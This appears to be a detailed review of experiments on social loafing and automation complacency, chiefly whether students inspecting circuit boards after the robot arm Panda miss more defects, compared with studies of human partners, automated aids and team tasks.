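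The idea is plausible. Uncovering 90% of a square image takes at least 22 or 23 positions of the sharpening tool, so a student who spent 11 seconds on a board had about half a second for each position. The student could easily keep moving the mouse while thinking about something else. The software recorded where the sharp square went, but not where the student looked or what they noticed.

However, the researchers did not measure mental effort. They inferred from the second checkers' higher number of missed defects that it had fallen. If missed defects are enough to show mental loafing, any experiment in which second checkers do worse will count as evidence of it, whatever the real cause. The researchers recognise that they need a separate measure and propose recording brain activity with EEG, which other scientists have used to calculate an index of mental engagement.

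People could also have changed where they directed their effort without changing the amount measured. Second checkers had about 24 marks to verify in each of the first three blocks. If they spent more time on the marked spots and less on the rest of the board, they might still match the solo inspectors in average time per board and area uncovered. The theory of group effort predicts this kind of shift. The mouse recordings might reveal it, but the published analysis averages over whole boards.

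Second checkers may instead have looked just as carefully but been less willing to add a mark. Someone who sees a faint line on a board that the robot has passed might reasonably decide it is dust. False alarms would help to separate the two possibilities, because people who are reluctant to mark anything make fewer of them. The paper gives no figures for false alarms, but in the later experiment by Cymek, second checkers who could see a human partner's marks made fewer false alarms than solo inspectors.

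It is also unclear when the problem began. The researchers suggest that second checkers became less suspicious after an hour of following a robot that made no mistakes. That may be right, but they did not ask the students how much they trusted the robot, and the first three blocks had no unmarked defects for second checkers to miss. Students might have searched just as poorly in the first five minutes as in the last 15. A new experiment could test this by using several groups of second checkers and having the robot fail in a different block for each. If trust builds up gradually, the groups that meet the failure later should miss more defects.

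### How others reported the result

The publisher and the press tended to describe the experiment as if it had settled these questions. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, an article for the journal's publisher, Frontiers, Brewer Gillham (2023) wrote that students working with Panda caught fewer defects "later in the task", once they had seen it flag many errors. This suggests that their detection rate declined, but there is no earlier rate to compare it with. Brewer Gillham also wrote that the students subconsciously assumed the robot had missed nothing, which is a guess about their state of mind.

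In *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off*, written for the British Psychological Society, Reynolds (2023) concluded that the students engaged in social loafing, but also reported that the groups made a reasonably similar amount of effort. Those two statements are hard to reconcile under the usual definition of social loafing. Gizmodo called the participants "human workers", but they were all students.

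In *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, the Wall Street Journal columnist Susan Pinker gave the second checkers' average as 3.2 instead of 3.3. She also concluded from the study that a person working alongside a robot is less likely to focus on details than one working alone. But the solo inspectors also had a robot working nearby. The difference was that the robot had apparently checked the second checkers' boards first. Cymek told Pinker that people are "over-reliant on the system", which is a stronger statement than anything in Cymek's paper. The paper says only that second checkers may have searched less attentively.

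Kathleen Richardson, a professor of ethics at De Montfort University in Britain, questioned whether the effect was social at all and objected to the idea that the students were collaborating with the robot. She argued that workers have always let a tool do whatever they think it can do. She also predicted that people would try harder if they could earn a bonus for spotting errors, according to an article republished by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals.

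Her objection is fair, and nothing in the data contradicts it. The researchers did not measure whether the students felt part of a team. The bonus would be easy to test, since the students in Berlin were working for course credits and the paper mentions no reward for finding defects. If a bonus closed the gap, that would show that motivation matters, but not whether people were relying on a teammate or a tool, because they would have more reason to search in either case.

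### The researchers' own reservations

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch acknowledge that their set-up was unlikely to create a strong team feeling. The students sat behind a partition and never had to communicate with the robot. Reminders of the robot included its photograph, its marks and the noise from its workstation. But the robot finished all 320 boards in 30 minutes and the experimenter then switched it off, so by block 4 the workstation had been silent for at least half an hour. The researchers recommend that future experiments measure team feeling directly and vary it.

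They also point out that loafing is hard to provoke in a laboratory, where people assume they are being watched. They tried to reduce this feeling by using a friendly experimenter who could not see the students working, and by letting the students read the instructions at their own pace. They suspect the effect would be larger in real workplaces. Onnasch told Brewer Gillham that motivation tends to fall much further during long routine shifts with little feedback, though the experiment did not test this.

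The effect might not be larger in workplaces, because Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues describe extra effort in groups outside the laboratory. Professional inspectors also have training and a reputation to protect, and they can be held responsible for a faulty part. But they may have worked behind the same reliable machine for years, which gives them far more reason to relax than one hour of correct marks. Cymek regards the laboratory setting as the study's main limitation and wants to test skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

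The last limitation is that the robot did not inspect anything. No student expressed doubts about the robot, although all had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and other systems. That is reassuring, but some may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Anyone who suspected that the marks were part of the experiment would have had good reason to expect a planted mistake and search more carefully, which would have made the gap smaller.

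The researchers chose a robot arm over image-recognition software alone because people tend to treat machines with a body as more social. They assumed that if people loaf with any machine, they will do so most with a robot. They did not compare the arm with software, so the same red marks might have had the same effect if the students had believed they came from an ordinary computer program.

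## Experiments that compare robot or computer partners with human partners

In the Panda experiment, the people who checked second always followed a robot's check, so the result can't show whether a human first checker would have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by keeping the task and the partner's record the same and changing only whether the partner is a person or a robot.

Several experiments come close to this comparison. Participants packed bags, filled in grids, assembled parts or steered a spacecraft, but they never checked a partner's work, so the results are only indirect evidence about searching for missed defects.

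### Packing gift bags

In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) asked people to fill gift bags with a given number and colour of cotton balls. Each person had either a human or a robot partner. In one condition, the partners packed separately. In the other, they put their bags in the same box and expected the researchers to evaluate them together. The robot worked nearby in both conditions, so the comparison separates the effect of sharing output from the effect of having a robot in the room.

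Neither the type of partner nor sharing a box affected how many bags people filled in six minutes or how many they filled wrongly. But people who had shared a box with the robot reported making the least effort, which *Lean back or lean in?* describes only as a trend in the predicted direction.

Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested that the number of bags packed might be too insensitive a measure to detect loafing, or that people hardly noticed they were in a team. Six minutes is also a short time for people to lose motivation. The self-reports are hard to interpret because people also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner. People who believe they outpaced a clumsy partner may feel that the work was easy, even if they did not slow down.

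### Working in a line with a computer program

A larger experiment did find a small drop in output. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, had 192 people at an American university work in lines of three. Each worker had 12 seconds to copy one colour of a pattern onto a grid before the grid moved on to the next worker. A correct cell earned one cent and a wrong cell lost one. For half of the participants, one of the three workers was a computer program, which the researchers called a robot although it had no body.

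The program was set to perform like the average person, which rules out the explanation that people eased off because their partner was better than they were. People working with the program still produced 8.3 cents less per five-minute period (*p* = .024). That loss is a little over 2% of the most anyone could produce in a period, about 370 cents.

Half of the participants received what they had personally produced, and the other half received an equal share of the team's total. The researchers expected the program to reduce effort more under team pay, because an extra cent then gives each of the three members a third of a cent. Suppose a worker values a colleague's money half as much as their own. With two human colleagues, producing another cent is worth

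1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3 of a cent

to that worker. If a program replaces one colleague, it is worth

1/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2 of a cent.

The worker's own pay is the same in both cases, but the reason to work has shrunk by a quarter.

Corgnet and colleagues write in the published article, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), that people underperform with algorithms, especially under team incentives. The 2019 figures support this only weakly. The loss was 9.6 cents under team pay and 7.5 cents under individual pay. Neither loss is statistically significant alone, and the two-cent difference between them is well within the margin of error.

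The difference was much larger among people in the middle of a line that included the program. Under team pay, they produced about 35 cents more per period when the next worker was a human than when it was the program. Under individual pay, the difference was only about five cents and not significant. Corgnet and colleagues attribute the team-pay difference to social pressure, arguing that people do not want the next worker to see that they have cost the team money.

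However, each line had only three places, so anyone in the middle with a human after them had the program before them, and vice versa. The same figures therefore show that people in the middle did better when the program came before them and a human came after than in the reverse order. Any harm from following the program was smaller than the benefit of having a human come next.

Corgnet and colleagues describe pressure from whoever comes next, but nobody came after the second checker in the Panda experiment. Replacing a human first checker with a robot changes who comes before the second checker, so their largest effect gives no reason to expect people to search less carefully after a robot than after a person. It would be more relevant to a factory where people inspected first and a robot checked after them.

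In *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, two workers completed tasks one after the other and earned a bonus that depended on how early they finished the joint project. A robot then replaced either the first or the second worker. Teams with a robot completed more projects and finished sooner, but the remaining human took longer over their own task. The researchers had predicted that the human would work faster, because a robot's reliable timing removes one reason to delay. Automating the earlier task, which leaves the person in the second checker's position, was more beneficial than automating the later one.

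A person who delays the joint project also delays the bonus, so the result is evidence of lower effort, though not of less careful work. In inspection, however, a person who spends longer on a circuit board is probably searching it more thoroughly.

Both experiments suggest that a machine partner most affects people who would otherwise have worked for a colleague's benefit. In *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, prosocial people tended to be more productive with a human than with a robot. Corgnet and colleagues found that, under team pay, people they classed as altruistic produced 15.8 cents less in teams with the program than in teams without it. Everyone else produced 6 cents less, which was not a significant difference, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the altruistic group's. Dislike of the program is a less likely explanation, because ratings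 of how pleasant or stressful the work was did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team.

Unlike the program in this experiment, an inspection robot is likely to be better than the average person at some parts of the job. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had people compete against a robot for money and found that human effort fell slightly as the robot performed better. This is not social loafing, because competitors do not share a result, but a very good machine may discourage people even without a team.

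### Avoiding a robot and relying on one

Gorny and Schäfer (2025), in *Adaptivity and Revealed Robot Aversion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, let people choose whether to involve a robot. They built a realistic production line with two stations, where teams made electronic motor components. The person at the first station could pass each part to a coworker at the second, who was either another participant or an industrial robot arm. They could instead use a "waiting queue", which completed the part after a set time (Gorny and Schäfer, 2023, *Adaptive Design in Human-Robot Collaboration*). The human workers earned €0.60 for each completed part with either option.

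People passed fewer parts to the robot than to a human coworker, although overall productivity was the same with both. Letting the robot adapt its speed to the person's made only a marginal difference.

The workers' reluctance to give the robot work differs from loafing, in which people leave work to a partner because the partner will do it anyway. Avoiding the robot also saved them no effort, since a part left their station whether it went to the robot or to the queue. If second checkers felt the same reluctance to depend on a machine, they should distrust its marks and search the boards more carefully. The missed defects in the Panda experiment are therefore unlikely to come from a general preference for robots over people. But someone who would rather not involve a robot may still rely on its results once they are on the screen.

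The workers also assigned more responsibility to robots than to human coworkers, in a decision that affected real payments. This fits the loafing explanation better, because a person who can blame the robot for a missed defect has less reason to look carefully. But Gorny and Schäfer asked about responsibility after the work, and the answers do not show that people who blamed the robot had tried less hard.

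*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for responsibility after a moral failure at work. People with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8 for people with a human partner, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People may be willing to blame a machine for slow production but not for a moral lapse. Both findings concern opinions about blame, and neither study shows how carefully people would inspect a circuit board.

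In *Play fair*, Wahn and Wiese (2025) measured how much of a visually demanding task people kept for themselves. Nineteen circles moved around a screen for 11 seconds, and six of them were targets to track. Participants chose which targets to follow and left the rest to a partner, and the two scores counted together. The supposed human partner in another room was software that never made a mistake.

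Of the 24 people in the analysis, 18 said they had tried to divide the targets equally, out of fairness. Wahn and Wiese compared all 24 with 26 people from an earlier experiment who had done the same task with a partner they knew was a computer. The people with the computer partner tended to hand over more targets, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .074). People also gave the human partner easier targets than the computer (*p* = .013).

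Fairness is a plausible reason, but most people also believed the computer could track more than six targets and the human only four, and that belief alone could explain why they handed more to the computer. The comparison also combines two experiments run at different times, without random assignment between them.

Tracking is closer to inspection than assembly is, because tracking and inspection both need sustained visual attention. Giving targets to a partner spared people work, whereas passing parts to the robot did not, which helps explain why people might avoid a robot in one experiment and rely on a computer in another. People still kept some targets for themselves when they could have left all six to a computer they thought capable of tracking them, which is more effort than would be expected from pure loafing.

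### When people do more with an AI teammate

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, found more physical activity and worse results with a supposed AI partner. Teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Ten teams had three participants each. In another 12, two participants worked with "Alice", whom the researchers described as an advanced AI. Alice was really an experimenter using a voice changer.

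The all-human teams passed through significantly more rings than the teams with Alice, the artificial partner. Participants working with Alice pressed their controls more often than people in the same roles in all-human teams, although Alice pressed hers about as often as a human in her role did. Trust in Alice rose over three sessions, but the all-human teams stayed ahead, and their lead was significant only in the second and third sessions.

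Qin and colleagues think the participants were compensating for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings, which would be the opposite of loafing. But the number of button presses is a poor measure of effort in steering, because a badly coordinated team has to correct its course more often. Participants also had little opportunity to loaf, since nobody else could steer in their direction for them. In inspection, by contrast, a second checker can skip part of a board and hope that the robot has covered it.

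People working with Alice blinked more, which the researchers interpret as a sign of either lower engagement or higher mental load. Because these interpretations have opposite implications for effort, the physiological measurements do not show whether people made less effort with Alice. Researchers who repeat the Panda experiment with EEG may have a similar problem unless they first establish what their signal means in a visual search.

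The groups also differed in ways other than the belief that Alice was an AI. Alice was an expert at the task, while everyone in the all-human teams was a beginner. She used an ordinary monitor instead of a virtual-reality headset, and the researchers ran the all-human teams in an earlier phase of the study. They excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams, five because someone did not finish all the sessions and eight because of technical faults, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If the all-human teams that dropped out were less committed, the remaining ten would make human teamwork look better than it was.

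### Changing the mix of people and machines

Introducing a machine also disrupts an existing team. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, randomly assigned automated players to teams playing a Nintendo game. Team performance fell even though the AI played better than people did. According to an interview about the study, *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), surveys during and after the experiment showed lower motivation, effort and trust. All-human teams playing alongside a mixed team also did worse in the first round after the change, so working directly with the AI cannot explain the whole loss.

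In *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks* (Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues, 2026), teams of three had 25 minutes to solve four puzzles in an escape room. Some teams were all human, while others had two people and an artificial agent, which was a plain computer box, an on-screen character or a lifelike humanoid robot. The all-human teams were more likely to solve every puzzle, but they took longer and made more errors. Some mixed teams did very well and others did badly.

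Cominelli and colleagues recorded times, errors and conversations, but not how hard each person tried. Every mixed team had one person fewer than the all-human teams, so the effect of adding a machine is mixed up with the effect of removing a person. Testing teams of two people with no machine would have helped to separate these effects.

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) measured self-reported loafing but had no all-human group. Pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent whose prominence on the screen varied across three layouts. Discussants with strong preferences reported less loafing in one layout, while their more flexible partners reported no difference. The paper gives *p* = .046 for the overall effect, but its test statistic corresponds to *p* = .056, so this modest result is uncertain.

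| Experiment | Task | Shared result? | What indicated effort | With a machine partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onnasch and Panayotidis | Packing bags | In one condition | Bags filled, self-reports | Same output, lower reported effort |
| Corgnet and colleagues | Filling in grids | Under team pay | Individual output | About 2% less output |
| *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation* | Two-stage project | Yes | Time on own task | Slower work |
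| Gorny and Schäfer | Assembling parts | Yes | No direct measure | Fewer parts passed on |
| Wahn and Wiese | Tracking circles | Yes | Targets kept | Fewer kept, not significant |
| Qin and colleagues | Steering a spacecraft | Yes | Button presses | More presses, fewer rings |
| Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski | Video game | Yes | Surveys | Lower reported effort |
| Cominelli and colleagues | Escape room | Yes | No direct measure | Uneven results |

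The best evidence that people put in less effort with a machine partner comes from the experiments with the grids and the two-stage project, where they produced slightly less or worked more slowly. In both experiments, people could help a human colleague earn more by working harder. An inspector on a fixed wage usually can't raise a colleague's pay this way, so the effect might be weaker in a factory.

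Much less is known about the effects of the number of people and machines in a team. Nenna, Nannetti and Gamberini (2026) note in *Opening Psychosocial Discussions on Multi-Human-Robot Work Teams* that research has focused mainly on one person with one robot. None of these experiments shows whether two people checking after a robot would each search less than one person alone, or whether a second robot would make people feel even less need to search.

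To isolate the effect of the type of partner on inspection, researchers could give everyone the same marked boards and vary only whether they say the marks came from a person, a robot arm or an ordinary computer program. Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one with Panda. If the type of partner changed the number of errors people found by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need almost 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

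## Experiments in which two people check the same work

Experiments with human pairs test whether people become less careful when a colleague does the same job. Researchers have also varied things that stayed fixed in the Panda experiment, such as how good the first checker is and whether the second checker can see the results. People made less effort in some of these experiments but not in others.

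### Two people monitoring the same system

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested whether two people in a flight simulator would catch more of an automated aid's mistakes than one person would. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not announce it, and a commission error as following a wrong instruction from the aid without verifying it or despite evidence against it. Two-person crews did no better than individuals at avoiding either type of error. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues also found no clear advantage for crews.

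This is surprising because two people checking independently should miss far fewer events than one. In another experiment in Skitka's report, people working alone with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, or about 41%. If two people each missed 41% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 17% of the time.

Perhaps each crew member monitored the instruments less closely because the other was there. But Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that the researchers in 2000 did not measure how closely each person monitored them, so loafing is only a guess.

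Domeinski and colleagues measured social loafing in a simulated chemical plant in 2007. People who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automated system verified its decisions less often than people working alone and were more likely to miss a failure. However, people working alone verified nearly everything, which left pairs almost no room to do better, so the experiment could not show whether two people were still safer than one.

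Cymek, Jahn and Manzey ran a similar experiment in 2016 with 36 people, nearly all of them students. Each person did three jobs at once for 48 minutes. They used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, drained and refilled coolant tanks, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. Some people were solely responsible for all three jobs, while the others shared the supervision with a partner at the next workstation but could not see that partner's checks.

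People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner verified 85, about a quarter fewer (*p* = .03). In each pair, at least one partner verified 125. Two people who each verified as many as the solo operators, choosing independently, would have covered about

144 × (1 − 0.22²) = 137.

Loafing therefore cancelled about half of the expected gain. The remaining advantage over solo operators was not significant (*p* = .18), and Cymek and colleagues concluded that a second person had not made the system more reliable. That conclusion is too strong for such a small sample. The published test also implies 36 separate scores, but there must have been fewer, because some of the 36 participants were scored as pairs. The researchers seem to have entered each pair's score twice, which makes the comparison look more precise than it was.

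The gap between the groups widened as the session went on, with solo operators verifying slightly more diagnoses and people with a partner verifying slightly fewer. The Berlin researchers predicted a similar pattern for the Panda experiment but did not find it. People with a partner reported feeling as motivated as solo operators did, even though they verified fewer diagnoses.

### Why expecting feedback helped

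Cymek reported two later experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Some people with a partner believed that only the team's performance would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance. Those who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, these pairs did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person.

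How much a 25% loss matters depends on how good people are at finding errors to begin with. The following figures assume that the partners' misses are independent.

| Found by one person alone | Found by two equally careful people | Found by two people who each find 25% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 70% | 91% | 77% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

Loafing on this scale cancels the whole benefit of a second person only if someone working alone finds at least about 89% of failures. Either Cymek's solo operators found that many, or the partners tended to miss the same failures. Feedback helps because each partner then finds as many failures as someone working alone, including many that the other misses.

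Participants received the feedback only after the experiment, so they cannot have improved by learning from it. Expecting someone to judge their individual work was enough. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel with a similar result. The researchers told some participants that they would log how carefully each person monitored the system and report it back. Unlike the number of defects a second checker adds, this measure of monitoring does not depend on what the first checker missed.

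Giving useful feedback to circuit board inspectors may be harder. In the chemical plant simulation, verifying a diagnosis meant opening two readings, which the software could count. The nearest equivalents in the Panda experiment were search time and the area uncovered, and second checkers maintained both while missing more defects. If a factory gave feedback on those measures, people might just move the mouse more. Feedback on detections would be better, but the factory would have to plant known defects to measure them.

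Kerr and Bruun's experiments are another reason for caution, because people made less effort when the group could do without them, even when their work was identifiable. In the chemical plant, people couldn't see which diagnoses their partner had verified, so they didn't know which checks were unnecessary. But someone checking after a robot can see its marks, and may feel dispensable even if a supervisor is tracking their individual work.

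### What the second checker knows about the first

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, had students look for 12 planted errors in a transcript-checking task. Some worked alone. Others believed a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or both a student and a faculty member would check the same material before or after them.

According to Cymek, students who checked after a highly reliable partner spent less time on the document and missed more errors, but students who checked after a less reliable partner did not. The Berlin researchers predicted the same fall in both effort and detections for people checking after Panda, but did not find it. Conte and Jacobs explained the results by how reliable the partner seemed, and did not emphasise whether it was a person or a computer. They also found that accountability made people more accurate and led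 them to spend longer on the task.

Bertović tested whether a first checker's good reputation alone would make second checkers less careful. The 55 participants were mostly trainees in non-destructive testing, which means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it. They checked a colleague's report on 20 ultrasonic images of the type of copper canister that will hold spent nuclear fuel. One group heard that the colleague had long experience of ultrasonic testing, and the other heard nothing about him. The two groups did equally well.

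The colleague's report contained three missed flaws, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Bertović had meant to include only nine errors, but the company that supplied the correct answers had made some measuring mistakes. People evidently noticed how poor the report was and judged the colleague more by it than by what they had heard about him. They rated their own work higher than his, and only five thought he had done better.

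Cymek later wrote that this colleague had detected only 66% of the flaws. According to Bertović's figures, he detected 34 of 37 (92%), and the 66% matches the share of his entries that had no error of any kind. The difference matters because a second checker can spot a wrong measurement or a false alarm by looking at the marked place, but must search to find a missed flaw. Most of the errors that damaged the colleague's reputation were easy to see. Panda made no false alarms, so students had no reason to doubt it unless they found a defect it hadn't marked. A robot that sometimes marks a speck of dust as a defect may keep people more alert than one whose only errors are misses.

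Bertović also suggested that people worked harder to compensate for the colleague, because their corrected reports were better than his original. But correcting even one error improves a report, however little effort the checker makes. The experiment had no group of solo inspectors, so it does not show whether the second checkers made more or less effort than they would have alone.

A 2011 study by Marold, which Bertović summarises, provides better evidence of social compensation. People who shared a monitoring task made less effort than people working alone, even after hearing that their partner was motivated to do well. They made more effort when they heard that the partner might slack off.

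### Showing or hiding the first checker's results

Cymek and Manzey ran two experiments in 2022, summarised in Cymek's 2024 paper, that varied whether the second checker could see, and so judge, the first checker's work. People again ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three jobs at once, but this time two people checked product quality one after the other. In the blinded experiment, where the second checker could not see the first checker's work, neither partner made less effort than people working alone.

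In the nonblinded experiment, the second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, and they verified far fewer products and found fewer quality defects. They did not put the effort they saved into the job for which they alone were responsible, so they were not simply being sensible and making time for other work. In both experiments, the pairs still checked more products and found more defects in total than people working alone.

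The second checkers who saw their partner's ratings also learned that the partner was very good, which those in the blinded experiment could not find out. The results therefore do not show that seeing the ratings alone caused the loafing. Researchers could separate the two effects by hiding the ratings while truthfully telling people that their partner catches 95% of defects. If second checkers still loafed, factories could not rely on hiding a robot's marks to prevent it, because workers would soon learn how good the robot was.

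Hiding checkers' results from each other also prevents them from influencing each other's judgement, which can improve accuracy even if effort stays the same. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to spot trains on the wrong route. Partners who checked independently were more accurate than partners who checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference. The study did not compare pairs with individuals, so it supports independent checking but does not show that collaboration made people try less hard.

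### Searching for the letter E

Cymek's two experiments from 2024 are the closest human counterpart to the Panda study. People again used the mouse to sharpen blurred images. The 320 images were patches of visual noise that resembled mammograms. People had to find the letter E and ignore the letter F. One image in ten contained a target, and each block of 80 images had nine targets in total.

The task also put people under slight time pressure. Four images appeared at once, and the frame around them turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. People could search for as long as they liked, but their instructions were to avoid the pink frame as far as possible, which left about nine seconds per image.

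Cymek randomly assigned people to work alone, as first checkers or as second checkers. To make the teamwork convincing, Cymek had partners log in together and then made the second checker wait about eight minutes for the first images to arrive. The computers were not actually connected, and everybody saw the same images in the same order.

The first experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, was blinded. Solo inspectors, first checkers and second checkers did not differ significantly in search time, area uncovered or targets found. Solo inspectors found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets in each block, first checkers found 4.47 and second checkers found 4.10.

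When Cymek combined the partners' results, the pairs had found an average of 6.38 of the nine targets, or 71%. Two independent people as good as the solo inspectors would have found about 64%. The pairs did better because each partner found slightly more than a solo inspector did. They were not especially good at catching each other's misses, since at the partners' actual detection rates, they would have found about 73% if their misses had been independent. Assuming independent misses therefore predicts a pair's combined result quite well when neither person sees the other's marks.

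The second experiment was not blinded and had 57 people in the analysis, 19 in each group. Second checkers saw scripted marks that supposedly came from their partner. The scripted partner marked all 27 targets in the first three blocks and none of the nine in the last block, and made no false alarms.

| Average | First checkers | Solo inspectors | Second checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time per image | 8.89 s | 7.62 s | 7.02 s |
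| Area uncovered | 91.3% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Targets found in the last block, out of nine | 4.00 | 3.21 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 3.84 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

Second checkers spent significantly less time on each image than first checkers (*p* = .007). This difference is not evidence of social loafing, because second checkers' search time did not differ significantly from that of solo inspectors. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second checkers arose because first checkers took longer than solo inspectors. The differences in targets found were not significant either.

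Second checkers differed clearly from people working alone only in raising fewer false alarms (*p* = .015). This fits the idea that second checkers are reluctant to add marks, which could also explain the missed defects in the Panda experiment. The reluctance did little harm here, because second checkers found almost as many of the unmarked targets as solo inspectors did. It may have worn off in the last block, when their partner's marks disappeared.

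Second checkers may also have known they were doing less. They agreed less strongly than first checkers that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 compared with 6.12 on a seven-point scale, *p* = .051). Cymek takes this as a sign that people consciously treated the second inspection as a quick check. If so, explaining what the second check is for might change their behaviour, but the evidence is one borderline result out of several ratings.

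In the last block, the pairs found 6.06 targets between them, nearly twice as many as the solo inspectors' 3.21. Such a large gain was possible because everyone missed so many targets. If two people work independently and each finds a share *p* of the targets, together they find 2 − *p* times as many as one person. That is 1.64 times as many at the solo inspectors' rate of 36%, but only 1.15 times as many at the 85% that solo inspectors achieved on the five unmarked defects in the Panda experiment.

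The figure of 6.06 does not quite describe nonblinded checking, though. Cymek combined what the second checkers found with what real first checkers had found, but the second checkers saw images from an imaginary partner who had missed everything, not the real first checkers' marks. If they had seen the four or so genuine marks, they might have searched less carefully. The pairs' total of 4.28 false alarms, by contrast, may make pairs look worse than they would be, because no second checker could delete a real partner's wrong marks.

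### Why people did worse behind Panda

Second checkers in the Panda experiment found 66% of the defects that the robot left unmarked, and solo inspectors found 85% of the same defects. In the experiment with the scripted human partner, second checkers found 34% and solo inspectors found 36%. The two experiments differed in several ways besides the type of partner, so these results do not establish that people rely more on a robot than on a person.

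The most important difference may be how the partner failed. Panda still marked 19 of the 24 defects in its last block, so nothing looked unusual. The scripted human stopped marking anything. Targets appeared in one image out of ten, so a partner who was still working properly would leave 40 images in a row unmarked only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). Halfway through the last block, second checkers had good reason to suspect something was wrong. They seem to have reacted, because the area they uncovered held steady or rose slightly while it fell in the other two groups. Cymek thinks they had probably noticed the partner's misses.

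The missing marks in Cymek's last block also changed the task, because the second checkers had nothing to verify and were doing the same job as the solo inspectors. Panda's marks may have drawn attention away from the rest of the board when they were present, but they could not have done so in this block.

Time pressure may have hidden a difference as well. Solo inspectors were already hurrying and missing almost two-thirds of the targets, so second checkers had less room to reduce their effort. The students in the Panda experiment, by contrast, set their own pace. A difficult task can also reduce loafing, because people are more likely to feel needed when their partner might easily miss something.

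Chance could explain much of the remaining difference between the two experiments. Based on the published averages and test results, the gap between Cymek's solo inspectors and second checkers was about 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The gap in the Panda experiment was about 0.7. With about 20 people in each group, the two estimates would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time even if the true effects were identical. Their average is about 0.4 standard deviations, close to what Karau and Williams found for loafing in general, and its confidence interval just includes zero.

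Cymek assigned people to groups at random, which gives her result slightly more weight. The Panda experiment is the better guide to a robot that develops a partial fault but still marks most defects. The next step would be to have the scripted human miss only some of the targets in the last block, as Panda did. A large drop in detections would suggest that how the partner fails matters more than whether it is a robot.

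### Going first, and having other work to do

First checkers generally did not loaf in these experiments. Bertović had 29 people evaluate ultrasonic images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that someone would repeat the task after them. Participants missed only about one of the 37 flaws in both cases, which left little room for a difference. Cymek and Manzey also found no loafing by first checkers, whether or not the second checker would see their ratings.

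Knowing that a colleague will see the results may make people more careful. In Cymek's nonblinded experiment, first checkers spent 17% longer on each image than solo inspectors, though this narrowly missed significance (*p* = .072). The first checker's extra time exceeded the time the second checker saved. A factory that puts a robot first gives up this benefit, because a robot does not search harder when someone will check its work. It also puts the person second, where people are most likely to reduce their effort.

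Loafing may have appeared so clearly in the chemical plant simulations, and not in the search for the letter E, because everyone in the simulations had three jobs. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload makes people more willing to leave a shared task to their partner. But Conte and Jacobs found loafing when students had only documents to check, so it can occur without competing tasks.

Part of the difference may come from what researchers could measure. In the chemical plant, people who decided not to verify something did not open the readings, and the software recorded this. In a visual search, software cannot record wandering attention this way. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give people the same search task with and without another job to do, as Cymek recommends. Students in the Panda experiment had nothing else to do for 90 minutes. If workload does matter,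 an inspector who also has to load trays and fill in records may rely on the robot more than the students did.

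## Experiments on automated aids and visual search: other explanations for the missed defects

People can miss defects after a robot has checked first even if they don't think of it as a teammate. Since the early 1990s, psychologists studying pilots and control-room operators have recorded similar lapses in people working with automated monitors and diagnostic software. Studies of X-ray and luggage screening have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even if nobody has checked the images before them. Either effect might explain, without social loafing, why the students who inspected after the robot Panda missed a third of the defects it left.

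### Relying on a machine that has always worked

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its errors warrant, usually after it has proved reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some people and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

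After about 20 minutes, people using a constant automated routine were much worse at catching its failures than people using a changing one. This suggests that a machine's predictability, as well as its accuracy, can make people relax.

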